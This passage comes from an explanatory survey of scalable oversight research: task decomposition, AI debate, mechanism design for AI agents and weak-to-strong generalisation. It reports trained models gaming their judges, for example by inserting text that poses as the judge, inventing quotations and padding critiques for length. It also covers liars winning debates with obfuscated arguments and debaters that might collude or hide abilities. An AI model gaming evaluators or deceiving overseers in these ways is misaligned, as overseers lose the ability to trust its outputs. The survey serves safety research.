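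Errors then passed from lower levels to higher ones. A summary that faithfully repeated a mistake from the level below could still get a good rating, because labellers compared it with its input, not with the book. Ratings for whole-book summaries were lower than ratings for any individual step. Labellers also agreed less when the input summaries were less coherent, so the feedback became noisier where errors had accumulated. Training on the higher levels brought no overall improvement.

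Wu and colleagues would have preferred to let labellers and the model consult the original text when summaries were confusing or contradictory, but the models of the time could not read enough text at once. That limit has since largely disappeared. Keeping all the intermediate summaries helps, because a reader who doubts a statement can trace it back to its source passage.

### Tests with recent models

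Splitting a long answer into separate claims and checking each one is now a common way to test its accuracy, according to *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025). For ordinary text, models do the splitting fairly well. *VetScore* (2026), which presents a method for checking answers to veterinary questions, examined 120 segments that a model had split and found problems in 9%. Most were minor, and correcting them hardly changed the scores. Too little splitting can also cause errors. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that claims with several parts were repeatedly accepted on evidence for only some of those parts.

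Even a good split may not improve the final verdict. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) split 399 rumours posted during breaking news into 1,169 smaller claims. Splitting improved the verdicts only when each small claim came with its own matching evidence. When the model saw all the evidence again with every claim, splitting did not help and often made the verdicts worse. Unreliable verdicts on the small claims could also cancel the benefit, though verdicts of "unverified" did less damage to the final answer than confident wrong ones. The program that did the splitting in the 2018 puzzles had a similar safeguard, returning a question mark when the sub-answers were inconsistent.

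*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested decomposition with people, using 191 questions on which OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was least confident. The model split each question into about nine parts and answered them. People gave their own answers to the parts where the model's confidence was below 80%, and the model then combined all the answers.

| Task | Change in accuracy (points) |
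|---|---|
| Questions about long texts | +25 |
| Very hard exam questions | +18 |
| Facts that require a search | +10 |
| Detecting deception (three datasets) | 0 |
| Graduate-level science questions | −42 |

Some of these figures come from only about 15 questions, so their exact size means little. The gain on long texts is also weak evidence for human oversight, because the model sent only 0.5% of the parts to people. The failure on deception is more informative. Given a conversation in which an AI gave gardening advice, the model produced questions about gardening but none about whether the AI was behaving suspiciously, so the answers could not settle whether it was.

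In a follow-up, Shi and colleagues had the model explain how each part related to the overall question. In this version, overall accuracy rose by two points, but people corrected far fewer of the model's mistakes. On questions about different cultures, the model had already answered 96% of the parts, so people mostly reviewed its work. People also recognised 84.9% of unsafe plans by AI agents, compared with 89.7% without help. Splitting a task does not keep human judgement independent if the model both chooses the parts and answers nearly all of them.

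Decomposition has meanwhile become a way to make models more capable. In *Recursive Language Models* (2025), a model calls itself on parts of a long input. A small model improved substantially after training on records of a larger model doing this. Like amplification, this method turns the work of a team of model copies into training data, but no person judges the parts, so the result provides little evidence about oversight.

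### Parts that remain hard to judge

The bridge example left some questions that only an engineer could answer. Bowkis and colleagues argue that in safety research, some parts will be hard even for experts. For example, assessing a new model might include deciding how relevant an experiment is when researchers ran it on a different model that they had deliberately trained to misbehave. Experts may disagree about this, and a wrong answer undermines every conclusion that relies on the experiment. The 2018 proposals assume that one person can judge each part correctly.

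Bowkis and colleagues accept that, despite this objection, splitting a judgement is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole. They consider it an open question how often that is true in safety research.

### Ten papers that rest on one assumption

Combining the answers can go wrong even when every answer is correct. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers on the safety of a new model that all assume the same theory of how such models work.

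A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose that, before anyone reads the papers, the model is as likely to be dangerous as safe. Each paper describes a test that a safe model always passes and a dangerous one passes half the time, and the model has passed all ten. Then

remaining risk = D / (1 + D)

where D is the chance that a dangerous model would pass all ten tests. If the tests are independent, D is (1/2)¹⁰, so the risk is about 0.1%. Now suppose that there is a 20% chance that the theory is wrong, and that if it is wrong, dangerous models always pass. D is then just over 20%, and the risk is about 17%. A reviewer who treated the papers as independent would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 170.

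Ten more papers of the same kind would leave the risk at about 17%. A single, equally good test that did not depend on the theory would lower it to 9%. Evidence that reduced the chance of the theory being wrong from 20% to 5% would lower the risk to about 5%. Reviewers therefore gain more from testing the shared assumption, or from finding evidence that does not need it, than from collecting more such papers.

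They first have to notice the assumption. Engineers who write safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) can map known dependencies with a Bayesian belief network, a diagram that shows which conclusions depend on which assumptions and how strongly. Bowkis and colleagues think such techniques may help, but they expect some dependencies to remain unknown. Copies of one model share training data, so they may make the same mistakes, and human reviewers share biases. Three results can be dependent as a group even if each pair is independent. Dependencies can also appear suddenly. If a new model learns to interfere with its own training, every paper that assumed it could not fails at once.

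Carlsmith is more hopeful about some of this work in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He argues that much experimental safety research looks like normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating, but he also thinks safety research may be harder to evaluate than other fields. That record depends partly on learning from failures, which is not safe with dangerous models.

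### Condensing the evidence

Reviewers would have fewer dependencies to trace if they had fewer papers to combine. An AI agent could pick out the most important ones, but then the reviewers would have to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues propose an alternative that they call compactification:

1. An agent studies a large body of research and writes a few new papers that capture what it found.
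2. A separate agent reads only the new papers and predicts the conclusions of the original research.
3. The first agent's score depends on how accurate those predictions are, and developers can train it to score higher.
4. People check the few new papers closely.

This is a suggestion for future research, and the paper reports no test of it. People would have less to check, and a program could compute much of the score. But the score measures how well the new papers represent the old ones, not whether the old ones are right. If all the old papers rely on a false theory, new papers that state the theory clearly will predict their conclusions very well. Reviewers would at least see the theory spelled out and could look for evidence against it.

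## Having two models argue before a judge

Splitting a question leaves an overseer with many parts to check, and nobody may notice that a part is missing. Debate passes both jobs to a pair of AI models that gain by exposing each other's mistakes. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed it at OpenAI as a training method. In the basic game, two models called Alice and Bob argue before a human judge:

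1. Alice and Bob see a question, and each states an answer. They may give the same one.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number.
3. The judge reads the exchange and picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information.
4. The winner earns a reward at the loser's expense, and training makes both models better at winning.

In one of the paper's examples, someone asks where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped after Bob's first statement would have chosen Bali without knowing about the passport, and one who stopped after Alice's reply would have wrongly ruled Bali out. The debate should therefore continue until neither debater expects to change the judge's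 mind with another statement.

The debaters follow a single line of argument instead of listing everything that bears on the choice of destination, such as beaches or prices. A debater who drops that line, for instance by suddenly proposing Hawaii, loses. A debater can win by refuting just one of the opponent's points, so a strong debater attacks the weakest point it can find. An answer that survives this attack would probably also survive the objections that the judge never heard, though surviving a weak opponent is much weaker evidence of that.

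Debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, honesty is the best strategy, and training should lead both models to it. A critic such as CriticGPT can mislead an evaluator with a false objection, but in a longer debate the other model can rebut the objection.

Most of the extra work happens during training. The finished model can answer without a debate, so users do not have to wait for one. A reward model can replace the human judge in most of the training debates.

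### Reaching one checkable step in ten rounds

Debate can save a judge a great deal of work on long arguments. Suppose Alice has worked through 1,024 transactions and reports the closing balance of an account, and Bob thinks the figure is wrong. If a judge needs five minutes to check a transaction against its invoice, checking them all takes 85 hours. The debaters can narrow the dispute instead:

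1. Alice states the balance after transaction 512.
2. If Bob accepts that figure, the mistake must lie in the second half. If he rejects it, there must be one in the first half.
3. Alice states the balance in the middle of the disputed half, and the debaters repeat the process.

The number of transactions in dispute falls from 1,024 to 512, then 256, and reaches one after ten rounds. The debaters then agree on the balance before that transaction and disagree on the balance after it, and the judge spends five minutes finding out who is right. Doubling the number of transactions adds only one round, so about a million transactions take 20.

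If Alice's closing balance is wrong, she must have made an error in at least one step, and Bob can always steer the dispute to such a step if he knows the correct balances. If her balance is right and she answers truthfully, every challenge ends at a correct transaction and Bob loses.

The judge sees only one step, but a dishonest debater can influence which one. Suppose the judge always misreads refunds, which make up 1% of transactions, and gets the rest right. About ten of the 1,024 transactions are refunds. Alice can put her false figure at one of them, and the judge will approve it. A systematic error that would affect one in a hundred random checks could therefore let a skilled liar win nearly every debate.

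### What a limited judge can decide

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources they need, to work out how much debate could help a judge in principle. They replaced the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as the square.

Such a judge, working alone, can answer only fairly easy questions. If one model supplies an answer with evidence, the judge can also settle questions in NP, the class of questions whose answers have short, checkable proofs. With two perfect debaters and enough rounds, the judge can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer could answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the calculation takes. Mathematicians believe, but have not proved, that PSPACE is much larger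 than NP.

The proof is short. Alice wins a debate with perfect play if

there is a statement by Alice such that, for every reply by Bob, there is a further statement by Alice such that … the judge accepts

and it was already known that every PSPACE question can take this form. Counting prime numbers is an example. No computer could test every number below 10¹⁰⁰, but Alice can state how many primes there are in total and how many in the lower half. If the total is false, at least one of the halves must be false too, and Bob points to it. After about 330 rounds they are arguing about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime.

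The theorem assumes that the judge never makes a mistake and that both debaters play perfectly. An honest debater might need an impossible amount of computation to know the right count at every stage. Irving and colleagues therefore treat the result as an analogy. It suggests that the judge's limits need not restrict what debate can settle, but it does not show that real models or real people can play the game well.

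The 2018 method for long calculations also works only if the calculations are deterministic, meaning that they give the same result each time. If a calculation involves random choices, Alice and Bob may disagree about a coin toss that the judge can never see.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) dealt with both restrictions. In its versions of the game, the honest debater can always win with a polynomial number of steps, even against an opponent that uses exponentially many. The calculation may also include random choices. "Doubly efficient" means that both the judge and the honest debater can finish in a reasonable time. The honest debater still has to be able to work through the argument, and in practice it may not be able to.

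### Flaws that neither debater can find

In 2020, Barnes and Christiano described the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a liar can win a debate even though the honest side knows that something is wrong. Irving, who had hired Barnes at OpenAI, recounted its discovery in a 2026 interview with the non-profit 80,000 Hours. Barnes had people debate physics questions before a judge who did not know the answers. Each time she found a trick that let liars win, she changed the rules to stop it, until she found one she could not stop. The liar would give a long, complicated argument that sounded right, and neither debater knew where its flaw was.

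A number puzzle shows why this is hard to fix. Alice claims that a 617-digit number is prime because it has no divisor between 2 and its square root. The number is actually the product of two large primes. Bob can run a quick test showing that it is not prime, so he knows the range contains a divisor. But he can't tell which half the divisor is in, because finding it would mean factoring the number, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. He therefore has to guess a half each round. His chance of guessing right ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024, and the dispute needs about a thousand rounds. Once he guesses wrong, he is disputing a true statement, and the judge sides with Alice.

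In this puzzle, Bob could win by showing the judge his quick test, but on many real questions he would have only a well-founded suspicion. Letting him win by saying "there is a flaw somewhere" would not help, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about a sound argument. Irving thinks the problem could affect any method of scalable oversight, including amplification, once people can no longer supervise reliably.

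Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a partial remedy in 2025, called prover-estimator debate. Alice, the prover, breaks her argument into steps. Bob, the estimator, gives each step a probability of being true, so he does not have to name the false step. Alice then picks a probability that she thinks is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that step.

Suppose Alice's argument has 100 steps, all of which must be true, and Bob suspects a flaw but cannot find it. He gives each step a probability of 99%. If the steps are independent, the chance that they are all true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, so Alice has not established her conclusion. To win, she would have to show that one of Bob's estimates is wrong. She can't do that if she knows no more than he does about where the flaw is.

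But if Bob is slightly too doubtful about every step, he could also give a sound argument of the same form 37%, and an error of one percentage point is hard to expose. The guarantee therefore needs a stability condition, which is that small changes in the probabilities must not overturn the conclusion. An argument with several independent lines of evidence could meet this condition, but a long chain of steps that are all essential could not. Independence is hard to establish, as the ten safety papers with a shared assumption showed. Alice must also know how to defend the true steps in her argument. Irving, who helped design this protocol, said in the 2026 interview, "We don't have a good solution to this problem."

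### Experiments with hidden information

Researchers who wanted to test debate in 2018 had no models more capable than people at most tasks. Irving and colleagues therefore suggested giving the debaters information that the judge could not see, so that their extra knowledge would stand in for better reasoning.

Their own experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Both debaters saw the whole image. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong digit chosen in advance. They took turns revealing single pixels, which they could not lie about, to a judge program trained to recognise digits from a few pixels. The judge identified 59.4% of digits from six random pixels. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest debater won on 88.9% of images, even though a win required beating all nine possible wrong digits.

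The honest debater did much better when the liar had to commit to one lie in advance. When the liar could instead win with any wrong digit that the judge settled on, the honest debater won only 74.4% of the time. The rules let debaters reveal only lit pixels, so they could not disprove an 8 by showing a dark patch where its loops should be, and the successful lies were mostly 8s and 9s.

Later tests used language, mainly multiple-choice questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. Parrish and colleagues (2022) tested one- and two-turn debates between people and found that they did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues had people hold longer debates and show the judge quotations from the story, then compared these debates with a single expert who argued for an answer that was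 wrong half the time. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters and compared judges who saw the debates with judges who had no help.

| Experiment | Judges | Comparison | Accuracy in the comparison | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | One expert, assigned a side | 74% | 84% |
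| Khan and colleagues | People | No help | 60% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | Language models | No help | 48% | 76% |

These comparisons were easy to beat. Judges who have to choose between two answers about a story they cannot read are close to guessing. An expert who has to defend a wrong answer half the time is a worse guide than a model that usually gives the right one, so open consultancy, in which the model argues for its own answer, would be harder to beat.

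Much of the gain may also come from the text being hidden from the judge. If the question is who stole a letter, a debater can quote the sentence that names the thief, and the judge then knows what the debater knows. If the question is whether a long proof is correct, quoting a line adds nothing, because the judge can already read every line but does not understand some of them. The debater has to explain those lines, and a dishonest opponent can offer a different explanation that sounds just as good. Success with hidden text shows that debate can bring out the right facts, but it is weaker evidence that debate can make up for a judge's lack of skill.

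Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested this difference in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* by having weaker models judge debates between stronger ones. When the debaters had a text that the judge could not see, debate gave better results than letting the judge answer alone. On tasks such as mathematics and logic, where the judge had the same information, the results were mixed.

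*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) helps explain these mixed results. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal studied debates on programming contests and abstract puzzles, without training the models on the results. For debate to help a weak judge, the critic had to be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge was after hearing only the first model's case. The judge also had to treat the critic's objection as a claim to check, and judges who only summarised it did not benefit. The judge's general ability did not predict whether debate would help.

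### Training models to debate

Most of these experiments tested whether debate helps a judge who is looking at finished arguments. Used as a training method, debate also has to withstand models that learn what persuades the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this at Google DeepMind, using competition-style mathematics problems:

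1. Alice, a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, writes a solution.
2. Bob, the same model with different instructions, writes a short critique of it.
3. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct.
4. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour and Bob's is the rest. If she wins six of the eight votes, she gets 0.75 and he gets 0.25.

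The judge did not change during training. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results. For comparison, they also trained Alice without Bob and trained a third version directly on the correct answers.

| Source of Alice's reward | Best accuracy on new problems | With further training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge who sees only her solution | 72.6% | Fell |
| Judge who also sees Bob's critique | 74.7% | Stayed near its best |
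| Known correct answers | 77.3% | Levelled off |

Debate improved the best accuracy by only two points, closing 45% of the gap between the judge alone and known answers. Kenton and colleagues consider the last column more important, because developers without correct answers cannot tell when to stop training. When the judge saw only Alice's solution, its verdicts became steadily less reliable. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained comments posing as the judge or as Bob. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. The judge stayed reliable for much longer when it also saw Bob's critiques.

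Some versions of Bob's instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, but he got more reward for attacking them, and by late in training he rarely conceded. He pointed out steps that Alice had really skipped, but he also quibbled over the wording of problems. In early trials without a word limit, he won almost every debate with long critiques because the judge was biased towards length, so the researchers limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words. They think that, without such restrictions, debate training with current models will by default teach the critic to fool the judge. However, a word limit can also prevent an honest critic from explaining a subtle error.

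Both sides had to be trained, since critics that did not learn during training worked no better than no critic. A weaker judge also needed a longer debate. When the researchers limited the judge to fewer than 50 words and removed its hidden reasoning, Bob began to invent quotations from Alice's solution. Letting Alice reply restored accuracy to nearly the level achieved with the normal judge.

Some attempts have gone less well. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which solutions became more accurate but the critic learned to exploit the judge with false objections. The models in that experiment had already nearly mastered the problems, which may explain the difference. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, Gould and colleagues (2026) imitated training by selecting the best of several debate statements. Adding a critic improved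 accuracy, but optimising the critic this way brought little further improvement.

Mathematics problems have definite answers, so these results don't show whether debate training works on tasks that are hard to supervise. Even in mathematics, it was hard to convince the judge of true objections. In a separate experiment, Bob learned to recognise wrong solutions accurately when the researchers rewarded him for correct verdicts, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The judge also had to decide whether Alice's final answer was right. Finding a flawed step was not enough to decide this, so the judge might then have to solve the problem alone.

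Debate training was slower too. The researchers had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable, and only about half of the training examples improved Alice's solutions.

### Whether debate could oversee far stronger systems

*Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records a 90-minute debate at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026 between Irving, now chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to be catastrophic. Yudkowsky began by saying that neither current human institutions nor anything close to them could align systems far more capable than people. Irving signalled strong disagreement, and they went on to discuss scalable oversight at length.

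Yudkowsky had already argued in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022) that sufficiently intelligent systems set against each other could instead coordinate, by reasoning about each other's code, and act as one agent. He also argued that a system trained to maximise human approval learns to exploit the evaluators' systematic errors. On this view, two superintelligent models in a debate would show the judge whatever suited them both.

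Irving disagrees, but not because he is confident in existing methods. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he said that nobody can yet prove that scalable oversight would work at that level, even in a simplified mathematical model. He expects a sharp change when systems pass human ability and thinks AI development should already have slowed down. He considers current experiments a poor guide to that change because today's models lose accuracy after a few turns of argument, while people can debate for hours. Short debates are also unlikely to reveal obfuscated arguments.

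Irving is more hopeful about what research could achieve. Researchers can write down a model of a superintelligent debater, look for rules under which honesty wins, and then test those rules in small experiments. AI systems could speed up this work because a program can check their proofs. He also thinks training might be self-correcting, with a model whose behaviour is close enough to good helping to supervise its successors well. He accepts that training might equally reinforce bad behaviour.

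The rules of debate offer some protection against the coordination that Yudkowsky describes. The debaters' rewards always add up to the same total, so they cannot both score higher by cooperating. If Alice lies and Bob stays silent, Bob gives up a reward he could have earned by exposing her. Kenton and colleagues ran a mild test of this with the weakened judge, instructing both debaters to mislead it. Training for the debate reward overrode Alice's instructions, and her accuracy rose to about the same peak as usual, but Bob kept inventing errors and often fooled the judge.

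That protection has two gaps. A model with a goal other than a high score might accept a lower reward to achieve it. Training also can't reward arguments that a model never tries, so if Bob never tries to expose a certain lie, he won't learn that doing so would raise his score. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute, therefore treats debate as one part of a larger solution. Debate would also need guarantees that models explore enough strategies in training, a solution to obfuscated arguments, and good human judgements. Even with all of these, it would ensure only that the training signal rewards the right behaviour.

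### When rivalry makes agents honest

For decades, economists have studied the related question of how to design rules under which people do best by revealing their private information. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, apply this theory to AI agents whose goals and abilities are unknown. They assume an agent can hide an ability but cannot fake one it lacks.

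Testing a single agent before deciding what it is allowed to do may be useless. If more capable agents have goals further from the designer's, the best the designer can do is to give every agent the same permissions, whatever the tests show. If more capable agents have goals closer to the designer's, the designer can do as well as someone who already knew the agents' abilities and goals.

A second agent can help if the designer links the two agents' rewards. Bergemann and colleagues prove that this can bring both agents' actions close to what the designer wants, provided that the agents' biases follow a known pattern with few unknowns. For example, two agents might know that the ideal room temperature is 20 degrees, while the designer does not. One agent prefers 23 degrees and the other prefers 17. Each loses the square of the distance between its own setting and the one it prefers. The designer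 adds a penalty of 10 times the square of the difference between the two settings. Each agent's best choice then depends on the other's, and they settle at about 20.1 and 19.9. The designer needed to know only that the biases were opposite, not their size or the ideal temperature. This rule does not protect against a shared bias, because two agents that both preferred 23 degrees would choose 23 and incur no penalty.

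Another arrangement uses a weak monitor that can detect a stronger agent's bias, for example by reading its reasoning, but cannot determine which action is best. The designer gives the monitor a set of reward rules to choose from. Bergemann and colleagues show that a well-designed set leads the stronger agent to take the best action even if the monitor is biased too. The result depends on the monitor identifying the stronger agent's bias correctly.

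They also show how agents could be made to report their own goals honestly, by scoring what each report implies about the other agent. Suppose well-meaning agents think there is a 70% chance that the other agent is well-meaning, and ill-meaning agents think there is a 40% chance. The designer treats each agent's report about itself as a forecast of the other agent's report, and pays

score = 1 − (forecast − result)²

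where the result is 1 if the other agent reports that it is well-meaning and 0 if it does not. If the other agent is honest, an ill-meaning agent expects a score of 0.76 for telling the truth and 0.67 for claiming to be well-meaning. The difference is small, but a training reward is only a number, so the designer can multiply it until lying costs more than it could gain.

This works only if agents with different goals hold different beliefs about each other. If both kinds thought the chance was 70%, lying would not lower an agent's score. Bergemann and colleagues present the result as a theoretical benchmark and note that current models may not have such detailed beliefs. Honesty is also not the only stable outcome in this example. If every agent claims to be well-meaning, making that claim scores 0.91 and admitting bad intentions scores 0.64, so no agent gains by being the first to tell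 the truth. Bergemann and colleagues leave ruling out such unwanted outcomes to future work.

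## Training a strong model on weaker labels

Critics, decomposition and debate are all meant to improve the evaluator's judgement. Another approach is to train the model on feedback from an evaluator who knows less than it does, and rely on the model to learn what the evaluator meant to reward without copying the evaluator's mistakes. Researchers call it weak-to-strong generalisation when a strong model trained on a weaker evaluator's labels outperforms that evaluator. Weak labels are quick and cheap to collect, so the approach depends mainly on how many of their errors the model copies.

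### Why a student can outdo its teacher

Suppose a teacher marks 1,000 maths solutions as right or wrong and makes 200 mistakes, and a student model trains on the marks. If the mistakes are random, the best way to predict the teacher's marks on new solutions is to mark every solution correctly, so a student that learns to do this makes no mistakes, even though it agrees with the teacher only 80% of the time.

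Now suppose the teacher marks short solutions perfectly but accepts every long one. If 400 solutions are long and half are wrong, the teacher again makes 200 mistakes. But the rule "correct or long" now matches all 1,000 marks, and a student that learns it will be wrong as often as the teacher. Systematic errors are easy to learn, unlike random ones, and learning them improves the student's fit to the labels.

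The student must also be able to recognise a correct solution. A large language model has usually learned a good deal of mathematics from its general training, so the teacher's labels only have to indicate which of the things it can recognise are wanted. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) analyses weak-to-strong generalisation as drawing out features that the strong model already has. However, the error bounds in *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) imply that the teacher must be reasonably good, and that too much training on its labels makes the student fit the teacher's errors.

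### Small models as teachers

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, ran the first large test of the idea at OpenAI, with a small model in place of the human evaluators:

1. The researchers trained a small model, the teacher, on gold labels for half of the data.
2. The teacher labelled the other half.
3. The researchers trained a larger model, the student, on the teacher's labels.
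4. They trained another copy of the larger model on gold labels to find its ceiling, the accuracy it reaches with correct supervision.

The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest had used about ten million times as much training compute as the smallest. The researchers scored each student by the share of the gap between teacher and ceiling that it closed:

performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

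If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling model 80%, the student has recovered 15 of the 20 points between the teacher and the ceiling model, or 75% of the gap, but it still gets a quarter of the questions wrong. A student that copies its teacher recovers 0%.

| Task | Gap recovered with plain training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks with yes-or-no answers | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding confidence, which raised the figure from about 25% to nearly 80% for the weakest teacher and largest student |
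| Chess puzzles | Near 0% with the weakest teachers, over 40% for some closely matched pairs | Training through two models of intermediate size |
| Predicting which ChatGPT answer people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% | First training on the conversations without the preferences, which added 10 to 20 points |

The confidence method mixes the teacher's label with the student's own verdict:

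training target = (1 − α) × teacher's label + α × student's verdict

Suppose the teacher gives a statement a 70% chance of being true and the student predicts it is false. With α = 0.75, the value used for the largest students, the target is 0.25 × 70% + 0.75 × 0% = 17.5%, so the student can keep its prediction. This helps if the student tends to be right when the two disagree. Otherwise it reinforces the student's mistakes.

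The last row of the table is the most worrying for oversight because RLHF trains models against this kind of preference predictor. Burns and colleagues concluded that plain RLHF would probably work poorly for models far more capable than people. They did not train any model against the weakly supervised reward models, so the experiments don't show how easily a model could game one.

### How much depends on the kind of error

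Burns and colleagues also tested how the teacher's errors affect the student. In one experiment, they flipped correct labels at random until the labels were only as accurate as a weak model's, and students became much more accurate than the labels. In another, they made the teacher easy to copy by adding its verdict to every question, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?" Plain training then recovered almost none of the gap, and the confidence method recovered about 5%.

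With ordinary weak teachers, larger students copied fewer of the teacher's errors than smaller ones did. But when the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy on the preference task often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. Stopping at the peak would have recovered about five more percentage points of the gap, but finding the peak requires gold labels.

Human teachers might get worse results for two reasons. Language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, so human errors may be much easier for them to imitate than a small model's errors. That writing also contains many of the right answers to the test questions, whereas nobody has written down the answers to problems beyond human ability. Burns and colleagues partly addressed the second concern by using as the student an image model that had never trained on labelled pictures. The teacher was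 right 56.6% of the time, the student 64.2% and the ceiling model 74.9%, so the student recovered about 42% of the gap between teacher and ceiling.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes a remedy for systematic errors by evaluators, such as a preference for flattery. During training, the prompt describes the evaluator, including its weaknesses. After training, the prompt describes an ideal evaluator instead. If the model has learned to tailor its answers to the description, it should stop flattering. The method requires developers to know the weakness well enough to describe it.

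### Reward models on unfamiliar data

A reward model that does well on data like its training data may still fail on other data. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, had small models teach larger ones to predict which answers people find more helpful or less harmful. They then tested each larger model on other datasets that covered the same quality, helpfulness or harmlessness, but used different prompts and labelling rules.

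Students trained on labels from weaker teachers often beat those teachers on familiar data, but did so less reliably on new data. One method made a student 10 points better than its teacher on a new dataset but almost 16 points worse on the original one. Penalizing large changes in the student's internal activity during training worked better. This gave the best or tied-best result in 41 of 60 comparisons, though one student trained this way still scored 2.6 points below its teacher on new data.

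The study also shows a weakness of the usual measure, the percentage of the gap between teacher and ceiling that the student recovers. Some students scored 1,537.5% and others −1,315.4%, because the measure can give extreme values when teacher and ceiling are almost equal. For example, if the teacher scores 70.0%, the ceiling is 70.2% and the student scores 71.0%, the formula gives 500% for a gain of one percentage point. Le and colleagues therefore also report the difference between student and teacher, which is easier to interpret.

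### Correct labels for easy problems

Developers can avoid weak labels by training a model only on problems that people can label correctly and hoping that it applies what it learns to harder ones, which is called easy-to-hard generalisation. This avoids errors in the labels, but the training problems then differ from the ones the model is meant to solve.

Evidence is mixed on whether training on easy problems helps models with hard ones. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 study by Hase and colleagues in which models trained on easy data did almost as well on hard problems as models trained on hard data. In Burns and colleagues' chess experiments, however, models trained on easy puzzles improved on average but did no better, and sometimes slightly worse, on the hardest puzzles than models without this training.

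Kordi and colleagues think earlier studies were too optimistic because most relied on people's ideas of difficulty. They used the results of thousands of language models to sort the questions in six tests into ten levels, then trained models on one level at a time. Training helped most on neighbouring levels. The benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty grew, and accuracy sometimes fell below that of the model before training.

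That study used only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce given answers, and the training method seems to matter. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) includes planning problems with varying numbers of steps. Training on simple cases improved results on complex ones with every method except plain supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning worked best.

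How hard people found a problem also had little relation to how hard the models found it. This could help overseers, because the problems people can label may include some that are hard for the model. But the problems people cannot judge may differ from the labelled ones in more than difficulty. For example, a model that has learned to check short proofs may not have learned to judge whether a safety experiment is relevant.

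### Labels that fit together

A model may know enough about a task to label the examples itself. In unsupervised elicitation, developers search for labels that make sense together according to the model, without any correct answers. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, score a set of labels as

score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

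Mutual predictability measures how well the model can guess each label from all the others, and α sets how much this counts. The search works as follows:

1. A program gives a few examples, typically eight, random labels.
2. It picks another example, and the model chooses the label that best fits the existing ones.
3. The program resolves contradictions, such as two different answers to the same sum both marked as correct.
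4. It keeps the change if the score rises, and occasionally if the score falls, so that the search does not get stuck. It can also revisit earlier labels.

The developers then train the model on the finished labels. Without the penalty for contradictions, the program could get a high score by giving every example the same label.

| Task | Accuracy after training on labels from outside | Accuracy after training on the model's own labels |
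|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? | 78.1% (gold) | 77.0% |
| Is this answer true? | 92.0% (gold) | 90.9% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5% (gold) | 79.7% |
| Which answer is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5% (one person's label per example) | 68.0% |

People judged the blog posts correctly only 60% of the time, so on that task the method drew out an ability that human labels could not have taught well. The researchers also used the method to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored as well as one trained with Anthropic's usual human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety but lower on maths and code. The scores came from another Anthropic reward model, so people might have rated the two assistants differently.

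The method finds only concepts that already stand out to the model. When the researchers defined the better poem as the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than guessing. This failure is fairly harmless, because people can tell a model directly that they prefer poems about the sun.

A worse failure is possible when some other concept stands out more than the truth. Labelling political claims by which party would agree with them gives a perfectly consistent set of labels, and nothing in the score marks it as the wrong set. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a range of related methods, including some that look for a pattern in the model's internal activity that separates true from false:

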